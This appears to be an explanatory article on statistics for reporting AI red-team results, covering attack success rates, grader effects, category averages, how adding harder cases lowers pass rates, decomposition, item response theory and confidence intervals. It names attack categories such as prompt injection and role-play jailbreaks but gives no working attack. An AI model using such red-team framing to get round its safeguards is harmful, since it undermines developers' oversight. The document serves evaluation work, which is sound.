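# Reporting red-team results by category when the test suite is small and gets harder

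## What a red-team suite counts

A red-team suite is a set of adversarial test cases that developers or outside evaluators run against an AI system to see whether it misbehaves when someone tries to make it. For example, an evaluator might ask a chatbot for something its developer forbids, or hide an instruction in a document that an AI assistant has to summarise. Evaluators usually publish a pass rate, the share of cases in which the system behaved acceptably, for the whole suite and for each category of attack or harm. People use these rates to compare versions of a system, which is difficult when a category has only ten or twenty cases, and more so when evaluators have added harder cases between versions.

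Red teaming includes more than running a suite. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as structured testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", commonly with the developer's cooperation and under controlled conditions. That covers both specialists improvising for weeks and a script that sends the same prompts every night. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) finds no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming. A suite is a scripted form of it. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, gives refusal testing (checking that a system declines forbidden requests) as an example of red teaming that evaluators can automate.

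Each case has a goal (what the attacker wants from the system), an attack (the form the request takes) and a criterion for passing. To run the case, the evaluator sends the attack, records what the system does and gives the record to a grader. The record may be one reply, a long conversation or a series of actions with software tools. The grader, which decides whether the system passed, may be a person, a fixed rule such as a search for refusal phrases, or another AI model following written instructions. Inspect, the testing framework of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has much the same division, with a dataset that holds the samples, a "solver" that produces the response and a "scorer" that evaluates it.

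The measured attack success rate can depend heavily on the grader. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, gave the same saved responses to eight graders from published red-teaming papers. Of 520 responses from Llama 3, one grader counted 1.9% as successful attacks and another counted 7.7%. The higher figure came from a moderation filter that scores responses without seeing the request, and it had flagged some refusals because they mentioned bombs. Changing the cutoff also changed the success rate. With one set of scores from one to five, counting scores of three or more gave 4.6%, while counting only fives gave 1.3%. Human labelling of the Llama 3 responses gave 5.0%, but a single author did all of it, so this figure is a reference point rather than the true rate. Anyone comparing two versions of a system should keep the grader, its instructions and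 its cutoff the same, or regrade the old responses with the new grader.

### Pass rate and attack success rate

Researchers more often report the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attacks, or of attack goals, that the grader counts as successful. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 used it. If the ASR and the pass rate are calculated over the same unit, they add up to 100%, so a pass rate of 90% means an ASR of 10%.

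Attack success rates (ASRs) often count different units. Microsoft's documentation for its AI Red Teaming Agent, an automated scanning tool, defines ASR as successful attacks divided by total attacks. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published ASRs for jailbreaks (attacks meant to get a model past its safety training) give the fraction of goals met, and that studies allow different numbers of attempts at each goal before counting it as a failure.

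The sample output in *Reading the report*, a documentation page for the Strands Agents toolkit for building AI agents, has three goals and two attack strategies for each, which makes six attacks. Four of the six succeeded, so the ASR by attacks is 66.7%. At least one strategy succeeded on every goal, so the ASR by goals is 100%. The ASR also depends on how errors are counted. In a variant of the same output, one attack ends in an error, and the toolkit excludes it because an error shows neither a breach nor a defence. That leaves three successes in five attacks, or 60%. Counting the error as a successful defence would have given 50%.

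Repeated attempts widen the gap between the two counts. If every attempt at a goal succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a 1% chance per attempt grows to about 60% over 90 attempts, with no change in the system or the attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found this problem in a published comparison of two attack methods. The study reported attack success rates of 89% and 31%, but the 89% came from picking the highest-scoring of 392 responses to each prompt and the 31% from one response to each, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the methods.

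### Looking for a failure and estimating a rate

Much red teaming doesn't need percentages. The team looks for any failure it can find, changes its approach when something looks promising, and stops when it has found enough or run out of time. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red teaming a type of "existence proof" because it yields examples of bad behaviour, including kinds that nobody had thought to look for. If the team can reproduce a failure, the weakness exists, regardless of the size of the suite or how many other cases pass.

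Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses odds to describe how test results bear on whether a system is capable of some harmful output at all. A reproduced failure multiplies the odds that it is by 1/ε, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure that did not happen. If ε is one in a hundred, the odds increase by a factor of 100. The strength of this evidence depends on ε, so false positives matter. Strands Agents advises users to read the full conversation and confirm a real violation before they fix anything, and Microsoft warns of false positives in its own tool. A clean result leaves the odds about the same when the behaviour is rare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also cautions that finding nothing does not mean the risk is low, because red teams frequently miss bugs, especially when they have limited access or resources.

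How often a system fails is a separate question, and answering it takes a fixed list of cases, a fixed procedure and a count of the passes as well as the failures. A single failure says little about frequency and can even point the "wrong" way. One of Kaur's examples has 520 prompts and two hypotheses, that the system produces harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. At 1% one would expect about five harmful outputs, at 0.5% two or three. Exactly one harmful output therefore favours the lower rate, by a factor of nearly seven, although it also proves that the system can do harm. Both conclusions are correct. (The paper is a preprint by a single author at APIsec Research Labs, but this part is elementary probability and easy to check.)

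It also helps to state what an estimated rate measures. Kaur stresses that the rate depends on the model, the attack method, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol, so changing any of the last four can change the rate even if the model stays the same. NIST distinguishes a system's performance on the particular test items from its performance on the larger population of similar items, and one percentage may be meant to convey either or both. A suite measures the first directly but provides only an estimate of the second, and that estimate is rough when a category has ten cases.

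### Categories and the two averages

A category is a named group of cases. Evaluators sort cases by type of harm (what would go wrong if the attack worked) or by type of attack (how the attacker goes about it). Microsoft's tool has separate lists of four harm categories (hateful and unfair, sexual, violent, and self-harm-related content) and 24 attack strategies. A request for violent content in encoded text counts under violence in a table by harm and under encoding in a table by attack, so evaluators should not add or average rates across the two tables. Crossing the lists would give 96 combinations, too many for a small suite to include even one case of each. Microsoft's *Task 01*, a training exercise for the tool, uses 20 attack prompts, five for each type of harm.

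The way a report sorts attacks can change what readers conclude. In the six-attack sample from Strands Agents, sorting by harm shows that the system withstood one of four attacks aimed at sensitive data and one of two prompt injections, which looks like general weakness. Sorting by attack strategy shows that it withstood two of three attacks using one strategy and none of the three using the other, which looks like one effective attack strategy. Six attacks are too few to support either reading. The labels also vary between sources. Strands Agents lists prompt injection, the planting of instructions in what a system reads, as a risk, while Microsoft lists it as an attack strategy.

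A category of forbidden use may also include prompts that aren't clearly forbidden. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a published set of 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 such categories. In the category for political activities, they judged that complying with one prompt would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly harmless. The study that introduced the prompts had reported an ASR above 80% in that category for two OpenAI models and treated it as a failure to enforce the policy, but one clear violation among ten prompts is too few to support that conclusion.

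There are two common ways to get from category results to one overall figure. The pooled average divides all passes by all cases, so every case has equal weight. The average of category rates takes the pass rate of each category and then the mean of those rates, so every category has equal weight. If category *c* has *n*<sub>c</sub> cases and *k*<sub>c</sub> passes, and there are *C* categories:

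- pooled average = Σ*k*<sub>c</sub> / Σ*n*<sub>c</sub>
- average of category rates = (1/*C*) Σ(*k*<sub>c</sub>/*n*<sub>c</sub>)

The pooled pass rate and the average of the category pass rates are identical when all categories are the same size, but otherwise they can differ a lot. Suppose a system passes 76 of 80 direct requests (95%) and 8 of 20 prompt injections (40%). The pooled rate is 84 out of 100, or 84%, while the average of the category rates is 67.5%. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's grouping function prints a figure for each category and another labelled "all", which pools the samples by default but can average the groups instead.

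I would not call either figure the real overall pass rate.

The pooled average depends on how many cases the suite happens to contain for each type of attack. The average of category rates gives a category of five cases the same weight as one of five hundred. An average weighted by how often each type of attack occurs in real use would have a clearer meaning, but it requires usage data that a suite does not contain.

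### An invented suite

Version 1 of a made-up suite has 40 cases, ten in each of four categories of attack. In direct requests, the attacker simply asks. In role-play, the attacker puts the request inside a fiction; in encoded text, the attacker writes it in a cipher or unusual notation; and in prompt injection, the attacker hides it in material that the system reads. Each case runs once and one grader marks them all, so the pass rate and the ASR add up to 100%. System A passes 36 of the 40 cases, or 90%.

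The evaluators then write version 2, which keeps the 40 cases unchanged (the core cases) and adds 20 harder ones (the added cases). Ten of the added cases are prompt injections, and A passes five. The other ten form a new category, multi-turn, in which the attacker attacks the system over several messages, and A passes four. A's results on the core cases are the same as before.

| Category | Core cases passed | Added cases passed | Version 2 total | Version 2 pass rate |
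|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests | 10 of 10 | none added | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Role-play | 9 of 10 | none added | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Encoded text | 9 of 10 | none added | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| Prompt injection | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 13 of 20 | 65% |
| Multi-turn | no core cases | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| All cases | 36 of 40 | 9 of 20 | 45 of 60 | 75% |

On version 1, the pooled average and the average of the five category rates are both 90%, because the categories are the same size. On version 2, they are 75% and 77%. The published figures show A's pass rate falling from 90% to 75%, its ASR rising from 10% to 25%, and its pass rate on prompt injection falling from 80% to 65%. Nobody retrained A or changed its settings between the two runs, so these figures don't show that A got worse.

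## Why adding harder cases lowers the overall pass rate

System A's overall pass rate fell by 15 points because the evaluators added cases that A passes less often than the old ones. Four numbers determine the size of such a fall. Suppose a system passes a share *P* of *n* core cases and a share *q* of *m* added cases. It passes *nP* + *mq* cases out of *n* + *m*, and subtracting that rate from *P* leaves

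fall in the overall pass rate = *m*/(*n* + *m*) × (*P* − *q*)

The overall pass rate falls by the added cases' share of the new suite multiplied by the difference between the pass rates on the original and added cases. For A, the drop is 20/60 × (0.90 − 0.45) = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

If A kept passing 45% of added cases, its overall pass rate would fall by 5 percentage points after 5 additions and by 22.5 after 40. The rate could approach 45% but never drop below it. Adding cases that A passes 90% of the time would not change the rate, and adding easier ones would raise it, so a developer could improve a score by adding easy cases.

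Both of A's scores are correct, but they measure A on different sets of cases. Chouldechova and colleagues liken such mismatches to a clinical trial that compares three-year survival under one treatment with two-year survival under another. Recruiting more patients would make both figures more precise but would not improve the comparison. Similarly, 90% and 75% would still measure different things if each suite had a thousand cases.

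### Why a category table does not fix this

The formula also applies within a category. For prompt injection, A's pass rate falls by 10/20 × (0.80 − 0.50), which is again 15 points. A reader who sees only the category rates would reasonably conclude that A had become easier to attack through documents. The table would have to give core and added cases separately within the category to show that no old result changed.

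Averaging the category rates doesn't help either. The harder prompt injections alone lower A's average over the four original categories from 90% to 86.25%. Adding the multi-turn category lowers the average further, to 77%, but that category has no earlier figure, so it can't show a change in A.

Similar shifts occur between versions of ordinary capability benchmarks. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) labels the subject of each question in 54 benchmarks. The English MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice knowledge test, leans towards the humanities and social sciences, while 76.1% of the questions in its Korean counterpart concern science, technology, engineering or mathematics. A model may therefore score lower in Korean because it is worse at the language or because it is worse at subjects such as engineering.

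### Two systems with the same lower score

Now suppose the developer replaces A and has two candidates, System B and System C. Both run on version 2.

| System | Core cases passed | Added cases passed | Version 2 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 36 of 40 (90%) | 9 of 20 (45%) | 45 of 60 (75%) |
| B | 38 of 40 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| C | 33 of 40 (82.5%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |

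B does better than A on both the core cases and the added cases. C does much better than A on the added cases but worse on the core cases. Both look 10 points worse than A when compared with A's last published figure, which was 90% on version 1.

The comparison between A's old score and B's new one is an extreme case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference that holds in every group reverses in the combined data. In a well-known medical example, open surgery for kidney stones succeeded for 93% of patients with small stones and 73% of patients with large ones. Closed procedures did worse in both groups (87% and 69%), yet their overall success rate was 83%, against 78% for open surgery. Doctors had used open surgery mostly on large stones (263 of 350 patients), which are harder to treat, and closed procedures mostly on small ones (270 of 350).

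The reversal can happen only when the groups differ in difficulty and the two sides of the comparison contain different mixes of them. A's old score comes entirely from core cases, while a third of B's cases are added ones. If both systems run on the same 60 cases, the mix is the same, so a system that does better on both parts also does better overall. On those cases, B scores 80% and A scores 75%.

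B and C raise a different problem because they have the same total on the same cases. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* reports real examples of this among 15 openly available models. Among pairs whose overall accuracy on its English questions was within five points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points. When each pair's gaps were averaged across subjects, the median was 4.70 points. These questions test knowledge and reasoning rather than resistance to attacks, but strengths and weaknesses cancel in the total in the same way.

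### Splitting the fall into two parts

Demographers have long compared rates across populations with different mixes of people, such as different age mixes. A country with many old people can have a higher death rate than its neighbour even if people of every age are less likely to die there. In 1955 Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for splitting such a difference into a part due to the rates within groups and a part due to the mix of groups. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out the simplest form of the method, which applies directly to a test suite.

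For each group of cases, let *s* be its share of the suite and *r* the pass rate on it. Then

- rate part = Σ ½(*s*<sub>old</sub> + *s*<sub>new</sub>) × (*r*<sub>new</sub> − *r*<sub>old</sub>)
- composition part = Σ ½(*r*<sub>old</sub> + *r*<sub>new</sub>) × (*s*<sub>new</sub> − *s*<sub>old</sub>)

The two parts add up exactly to the change in the overall rate. Going from A on version 1 to B on version 2:

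| Group | Share of suite, old and new | Pass rate, A and B | Rate part | Composition part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core cases | 100%, 66.7% | 90%, 95% | +4.2 points | −30.8 points |
| Added cases | 0%, 33.3% | 45%, 50% | +0.8 points | +15.8 points |
| Total | | | +5.0 points | −15.0 points |

The apparent 10-point fall combines a 5-point gain from higher pass rates within groups with a 15-point loss from the change in composition. Only the totals in the composition column mean much, because one group's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

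Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that the method needs only the rates and the shares, not individual records. An outside reader could therefore work from a developer's published table, as long as it includes A's 45% pass rate on the added cases. Without that figure, the reader can only put bounds on the answer, because the published totals of 90% and 80% are the same however A would have done on those cases. The rate part of the change from A to B could be anything from a loss of 4.2 points, if A would have passed every added case, to a gain of 12.5 points, if A would have failed them all.

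The result also depends on how the cases are grouped. When A is run on both versions, no rate can really have changed, yet applying the method to the five attack categories instead of to core and added cases gives a composition part of −10.6 points and a rate part of −4.4 points. (Multi-turn had no cases in version 1, so this assumes A's rate on it was 40% then too.) The rate part comes from the harder prompt injections, which the grouping by category mixes with the old ones, and not from any worsening of A.

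The total fall for C is also 10 points, but changes in rates account for only 1.25 points of it and the change in composition accounts for 8.75. The rate part is a weighted average of a 7.5-point loss on the core cases and a 30-point gain on the added cases, so its sign depends on the weights. C is 7.5 points worse than A with version 1's weights and 5 points better with version 2's. B is 5 points better than A with any weights, so a decomposition is much more useful for B than for C. For C, a report should print the core and added results side by side.

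Difficulty has a large effect on whether a system passes a case, but it explains a change in score between versions only if the mix of difficulties has changed. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives a similar example, in which a person's race may strongly predict poverty even though changes in the racial mix contribute little to the difference between two years' poverty rates. Vaupel and Canudas Romo, in *Decomposing demographic change into direct vs. compositional components*, make the same distinction for population averages that change continuously over time.

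### Frozen core cases and bridge runs

The simplest remedy is to keep the old cases unchanged and publish the pass rate on them separately. Readers can then compare A's 36 of 40 directly with B's 38 and C's 33. This assumes that the wording, the grader and the number of attempts have stayed the same, and that nobody trained the new system on the old cases. A developer who patches every attack in the old cases will get a better score on them, but the system may be no safer against a slightly different attack.

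Core cases also become less informative as systems improve. A failed only four core cases, so a much safer successor could beat its core score by at most 10 points. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (Wang, Yu and Zhang, 2026) cites two models that scored 91.3% and 90.4% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but differed by more than 20 points on the harder SuperGPQA. Evaluators have good reason to add harder cases, and they would miss most of what those cases show if they looked only at the core score.

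She and Lin (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production*, measured how well a frozen subset, or core, can stand in for a full test of a data-analysis agent whose developers kept changing it. They had 574 runs of a 519-question benchmark. They used the earlier half of the runs to estimate how hard each question was, sorted the questions into bands of difficulty and took one from each band. In the later half, a fixed core of 100 questions estimated the full score with an average error of 2.65 points, against 2.94 for questions drawn at random. With 200 questions, the errors were 1.40 and 1.79. Choosing questions across the whole range of difficulty helped a little. However, the benchmark stayed the same throughout and contained no attacks, so the study doesn't show how a core of 40 adversarial cases would perform after evaluators added harder ones.

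She and Lin also tried to save money by reusing old verdicts for questions that the agent had almost always passed or almost always failed. At the most aggressive setting, they ran about a fifth of the questions, and their estimate was off from the true score by 7.36 points on average. For a red team, this shortcut has a worse problem than inaccuracy, because evaluators who assume that B still passes whatever A always passed cannot find a regression on those cases.

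A bridge run is a run of the old system on the new suite. A's 45 of 60 comes from a bridge run, which is why the table above can compare all three systems on the same cases. The old system must still be available with its original settings, filters and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), and it may not be if a company has withdrawn a hosted model. Evaluators can avoid this problem by doing the bridge run before they retire the old system, when it takes only one more pass through the suite.

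A bridge run for A doesn't give evaluators a correction they can apply to other systems. Moving from the core alone to version 2 lowers the pass rates of A and B by 15 points each, but it lowers C's by only 2.5 because C does nearly as well on the added cases as on the core. If evaluators added 15 points to every version 2 score to make it comparable with version 1, C would get 95%, but its actual rate on the version 1 cases is 82.5%.

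### Fixed weights and chained versions

Evaluators can also fix each category's weight in advance and use the same weights for every version, regardless of how many cases each category contains. Demographers call this standardisation. If each of the four original categories always counts for a quarter, A's score falls by 3.75 points, from 90% to 86.25%, instead of by 15 points. Fixed weights correct for changes in the mix of categories, but not for changes in difficulty within a category. To remove the remaining 3.75-point fall, evaluators would have to weight core and added prompt injections separately.

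A new category, such as multi-turn attacks, has no weight from the earlier test suite. Evaluators can leave it out of the overall pass rate, which keeps the rate comparable with earlier ones but ignores a kind of attack they thought worth testing, or they can include it and start a new series.

The choice of weights can also decide which system scores higher. B and C tie on version 2 because core cases make up exactly two-thirds of it. If core and added cases counted equally, B would score 72.5% and C 78.75%. If the core counted for 80%, B would lead 86% to 81%. *The Flaw of Averages* (2025) examines 19 language-model benchmarks and finds that trimming over-represented subject areas shifts the overall score substantially where performance is uneven across areas, and much less where it is even. A's category rates on version 2 run from 40% to 100%, so the weights matter a great deal. Evaluators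 should set them before seeing the results.

When a suite changes repeatedly, evaluators can chain the versions. At each change, they run one system on both the old and new suites, and they compare successive systems only on a suite that both have run on. B is 5 points above A on version 2. Suppose version 3 is harder still, and B scores 60% on it while a later System D scores 66%. Adding the two differences puts D 11 points above A, although A and D have never run on the same suite.

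Adding those 11 points to A's original 90% gives 101%, which no system can score. Chaining assumes that a 5-point gain on one suite can be added to a 6-point gain on another, but pass rates don't work that way near the top of the scale. Each link also adds its own sampling error, and a mistake in an early link affects every later comparison. A chain is good enough to show that successive systems have tended to improve. For comparing D with A, running D on the 40 original cases is much more direct and takes little effort.

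### Equating scores with item response theory

Examination boards set new questions every year and still have to compare candidates from different years. Many use item response theory (IRT), a family of statistical models that estimate how hard each question is and how able each candidate is on a common scale. The simplest version, the Rasch model, gives a system of ability θ facing a case of difficulty β a chance of passing equal to

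1 / (1 + e<sup>−(θ − β)</sup>)

A harder case reduces the odds of passing by the same factor for every system. If evaluators know how difficult each case is, they can estimate a system's ability from whichever cases it took, and adding harder cases no longer lowers the result.

The model is simple to apply to the invented suite if all core cases are treated as equally hard, and all added cases as equally hard. A's odds of passing are 9 to 1 on the core cases and 9 to 11 on the added cases, so the added cases divide the odds by 11. Dividing B's core odds of 19 to 1 by 11 gives 19 to 11, or a 63% chance of passing each added case. The model therefore predicts that B will pass about 13 of the 20 added cases, and B passed 10. It predicts 6 for C, which passed 15. The model assumes that one ability score can describe each system, but no single score can describe C, which is worse than A on the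 core cases and much better on the added ones.

*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) has the same restriction when it places whole benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale. Its curves rank the models in the same order on every benchmark, so it offers an optional correction for models that depart from that order on particular tasks. Another solution is to estimate several abilities for each system, such as one for each type of attack, but that takes far more data. According to *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025), the earlier method TinyBenchmarks fits its data badly because it estimates up to 15 abilities from only 395 models.

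Estimating even one ability requires results from many systems. A, B and C together failed at most 13 of the 40 core cases, so all three passed at least 27. The results show only that those cases are easier than any the systems failed, which isn't enough for a finite estimate of their difficulty. Wang and colleagues mention another method that used 102 models to calibrate its questions, but few organisations have that many systems to run on a private set of attacks.

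Equating also requires the versions to have something in common, either systems or, more often, questions. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) combines records from two public leaderboards by giving each of the 22 models that appear on both a single ability per subject. Shared questions are called anchors, and core cases can serve as these. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) chooses anchors for each language by taking the quarter of questions whose difficulty ranking varied least across languages. It uses them to align the scales, then tests whether each remaining question has become harder or easier relative to English. A red team would need a similar check, because once developers have patched an attack, the case that uses it becomes easier for new systems only and is no longer a sound anchor.

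The closest example to a red-team suite comes from Wang and colleagues. They calibrated 293 test items on refusing harmful requests by collecting 40 responses to each item from each of nine models, over 100,000 in total, and then fixed the items' difficulties. When a new model falls outside the range of the nine, they write more items near its limit and run those on the nine models as well, which places the new items on the existing scale. This extends the scale without changing the difficulties of the old items.

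Their checks are fairly encouraging. Leaving out any one of the nine models changed its own estimated ability by at most 0.034 on the scale, which is less than one percentage point on a case that the model passes half the time. Estimates for individual items changed more, typically by 0.115. Across the study's four kinds of test, the typical change was 2.5 to 3.6 times what chance alone would produce under the Rasch model, so the Rasch model only approximates these data. Three of five new models were better at refusing than any of the nine. After the researchers added harder items, the estimates for two of these three hardly changed, while the third fell from 3.60 to 3.28. Anyone equating a harder suite for a new, safer system will likewise often have only reference systems that are weaker than the one they want to measure.

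For a suite of 60 cases and three systems, I think core results and a bridge run are a better choice than IRT. IRT becomes worth the effort when an organisation maintains a large bank of cases and runs many systems on it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a textbook chapter on red teaming as measurement, recommends such a bank, along with a written specification that sets a minimum number of cases for each category and a target spread of difficulty within it. Keeping the same spread from one version to the next would prevent much of the composition effect, even without IRT.

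### Cases that evaluators chose because a system failed them

Evaluators often build a harder suite by trying many candidate cases and keeping the attacks that succeed. This selection introduces a bias. Suppose a system has a random 30% chance of failing each of 100 candidates. A single run produces about 30 failures, and the evaluators keep those cases. If they run the same system again, it still has a 70% chance of passing each case, so it passes about 21 of the 30.

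The kept cases were no harder than the discarded ones. Their pass rate rises from 0% in the first run to 70% in the second, and if the developer applied a safety fix between runs, someone comparing the two will credit the fix. The reverse happens when evaluators keep cases because the system passed them. About 21 of the 70 cases that passed in the first run would fail in the second.

Real cases fail at different rates, and the size of the effect depends on how those rates are distributed. If half the candidates never fail and the other half fail 60% of the time, the overall failure rate is again 30%, but the system passes only about 12 of the 30 kept cases on a rerun. If 30 candidates always fail and 70 never do, it passes none of the kept cases. The average failure rate doesn't show which situation applies. Chouldechova and colleagues ran 100 harmful prompts at different temperatures (a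 setting that controls how random a model's responses are). The average success rate stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, while the success rates of individual prompts varied much more. Evaluators can measure how failure rates differ by running each candidate several times before choosing which to keep, and they should report results only from fresh runs made after that choice.

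Choosing cases because a particular system failed them creates a second bias, against that system, which repeated runs don't remove. Suppose A and B each always fail 30 of the 100 candidate cases, and nine of those cases are the same. Both systems score 70% on the full set, but on the 30 cases that A fails, A scores 0% and B scores 70%. A bridge run would measure this gap accurately, but readers would wrongly conclude that B is better. If A's developers chose the 20 added cases in version 2 this way, then B's and C's leads over A on those cases are very weak evidence that either system is better than A. Evaluators can avoid this bias by selecting cases with systems that won't appear in the comparison, or by keeping every well-formed case they write, whether or not it made a system fail.

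### When "the suite got harder" hides a regression

Readers can just as easily blame harder cases for a lower score when the system has also gotten worse. C passes three fewer of the original cases than A did, but C's developer could explain the change from 90% to 80% by saying that version 2 is harder, which is true, and most readers would accept it.

The two totals don't show whether the system got better or worse on the core cases. A system that passes 48 of 60 cases could have passed anywhere from 28 to all 40 of the core cases, depending on how many of the 20 added cases it passed. The published scores are therefore consistent with anything from a 20-point loss on the core cases to a 10-point gain. Knowing that the added cases are hard narrows this range only if readers also know how hard they are for that particular system. Developers, including OpenAI, change their test sets between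 releases, so readers need more than the totals to judge whether harder cases explain a lower pass rate.

In the bridge run, C is 5 points better than A on the 60 cases of version 2, but on the 40 old cases that form the core it is 7.5 points worse, a difference of three cases that may be chance. A developer who publishes only the bridge run reports C's result accurately but omits the worse result on the core. It is sensible to publish both and to list the core cases whose result changed. C fails seven core cases and A failed four, so between three and seven of C's failures are on attacks that A withstood. Someone can read those few records, rerun the cases and see whether they have anything in common.

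Evaluators can't do this if they reworded the old cases while adding new ones, because the suite then has no core of unchanged cases. They can still run C on an archived copy of version 1 if they kept both the copy and the old grader.

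## What ten or twenty cases per category can show

On the 40 core cases, A passed 36 and C passed 33, so C did worse on those cases in those runs. Readers usually want to know whether C is more vulnerable to attacks of this kind, but the scores also depend on chance. Different cases could have produced different results, and so could another run of the same cases, because language models generate text partly at random.

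Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates these two sources of luck. Miller treats the cases as a random sample from a much larger population of similar ones. The result on a case is *x*, the system's average result on it over many runs, plus ε, the luck of one run. If evaluators run *n* cases once each, then

variance of the pass rate = (variance of *x* + average variance of ε) / *n*

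Suppose one system has a 90% chance of passing every case, while another always passes 90% of possible cases and always fails the rest. Rerunning the same ten cases would change 1.8 results on average for the first system and none for the second, whose score depends only on which cases the evaluators happened to write. A single run of ten cases gives an equally rough estimate of the pass rate across all possible cases for both systems.

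Rerunning the same cases reduces only the variance that comes from chance in each run. In Miller's example, where the chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across cases, running every case twice cuts the total variance by a third, and running every case four times cuts it by half. No number of reruns can cut it by more than two-thirds in that example. Writing more cases reduces both the variance from chance in each run and the variance from which cases were chosen.

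Real tasks can differ a lot from one another. When AISI analysed four models on GAIA, a set of tasks for AI assistants, success rates across tasks had two peaks, and a statistical model that allowed for extra variation fitted better than one that did not. Someone who counts ten runs of each of ten cases as 100 independent results will therefore overstate how much they know.

Miller advises against removing the random variation between runs by setting the temperature to zero. This tests the system at a different setting from the one people use, and it can make results vary more between cases. In one of Miller's examples, it triples the variance between cases, which rerunning them cannot reduce.

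NIST distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of cases (benchmark accuracy) from accuracy on the wider population (generalized accuracy), and the right calculation depends on which one the evaluators want. The NIST report on this distinction, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), shows how a statistical model can estimate the sources of variance and the difficulty of each item. The rest of this section is mostly about generalized accuracy, since people usually have that in mind when they read "90% on role-play".

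People write red-team cases or generate them with programs rather than drawing them at random from a population, and attackers may do something else. An interval therefore describes only what would happen with more cases produced in the same way. Kaur points out that finding no failures on the test prompts puts no limit on the failure rate in real use unless one assumes some link between the test prompts and real requests, because all the failures could be on requests that are common in use and almost absent from the test.

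### Intervals for one category

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true rate in 95% of repeated samples. The formula in most textbooks uses the normal approximation, which assumes that the pass rate would follow a bell curve over repeated samples. With an observed pass rate *p* on *n* cases, it gives

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 9 passes out of 10, this interval runs from 71% to 109%. For 10 out of 10, the term under the square root is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%, as if ten passes proved that the system never fails.

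The Wilson interval, which Edwin Wilson published in 1927, avoids both problems. For every possible true rate, it asks whether the observed result would be surprisingly far away, and it keeps the rates for which it would not be. With *z* = 1.96, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The centre of the interval is closer to 50% than the observed rate is, and the limits can't go below 0% or above 100%. Here are both intervals for some of A's results:

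| Result | Pass rate | Normal approximation | Wilson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, 10 of 10 | 100% | 100% to 100% | 72% to 100% |
| Role-play, 9 of 10 | 90% | 71% to 109% | 60% to 98% |
| Prompt injection, 13 of 20 | 65% | 44% to 86% | 43% to 82% |
| Multi-turn, 4 of 10 | 40% | 10% to 70% | 17% to 69% |
| Core cases, 36 of 40 | 90% | 81% to 99% | 77% to 96% |
| Version 2, 45 of 60 | 75% | 64% to 86% | 63% to 84% |

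Role-play and the core both have a 90% pass rate, but the interval for role-play is twice as wide. A category of ten cases can show little more than whether a system usually withstands an attack or usually fails.

Even a large gap between two categories can be inconclusive. A passed 9 of 10 role-play cases and 4 of 10 multi-turn cases, a gap of 50 percentage points. Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two independent counts, gives a *p*-value of 0.057 for this difference. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the true rates were equal, and here it is just above 0.05, the conventional threshold for significance.

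For a category with no failures, the most useful figure is an upper limit on the failure rate. A system that fails a share *f* of such cases passes *n* in a row with probability (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this probability to 5% gives the exact one-sided 95% bound, *f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>, which is 26% for ten cases. A system that fails a quarter of all direct requests would still pass ten out of ten about one time in 18.

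The rule of three approximates this bound by 3/*n*. Kaur credits it to a 1983 paper by the medical statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand. It is very close for 100 cases (3% against an exact 2.95%) and fine for 40 (7.5% against 7.2%). It gives 15% instead of 13.9% for 20 cases, 30% instead of 26% for ten, and 60% instead of 45% for five. It errs on the cautious side, but at ten cases or fewer the exact formula is better and just as easy to put in a spreadsheet. The rule applies only if there were no failures. With one failure in ten, the exact one-sided bound is 39%.

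By the same formula, claiming with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10% takes 29 cases without a failure. Claiming a rate below 5% takes 59, and below 1% takes 299.

### How well the intervals work in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested interval methods on simulated results with known true pass rates. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation for large samples.) They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, then generated 200 sets of results for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases). They measured each method's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contained the true rate. A good 95% interval should have about 95% coverage.

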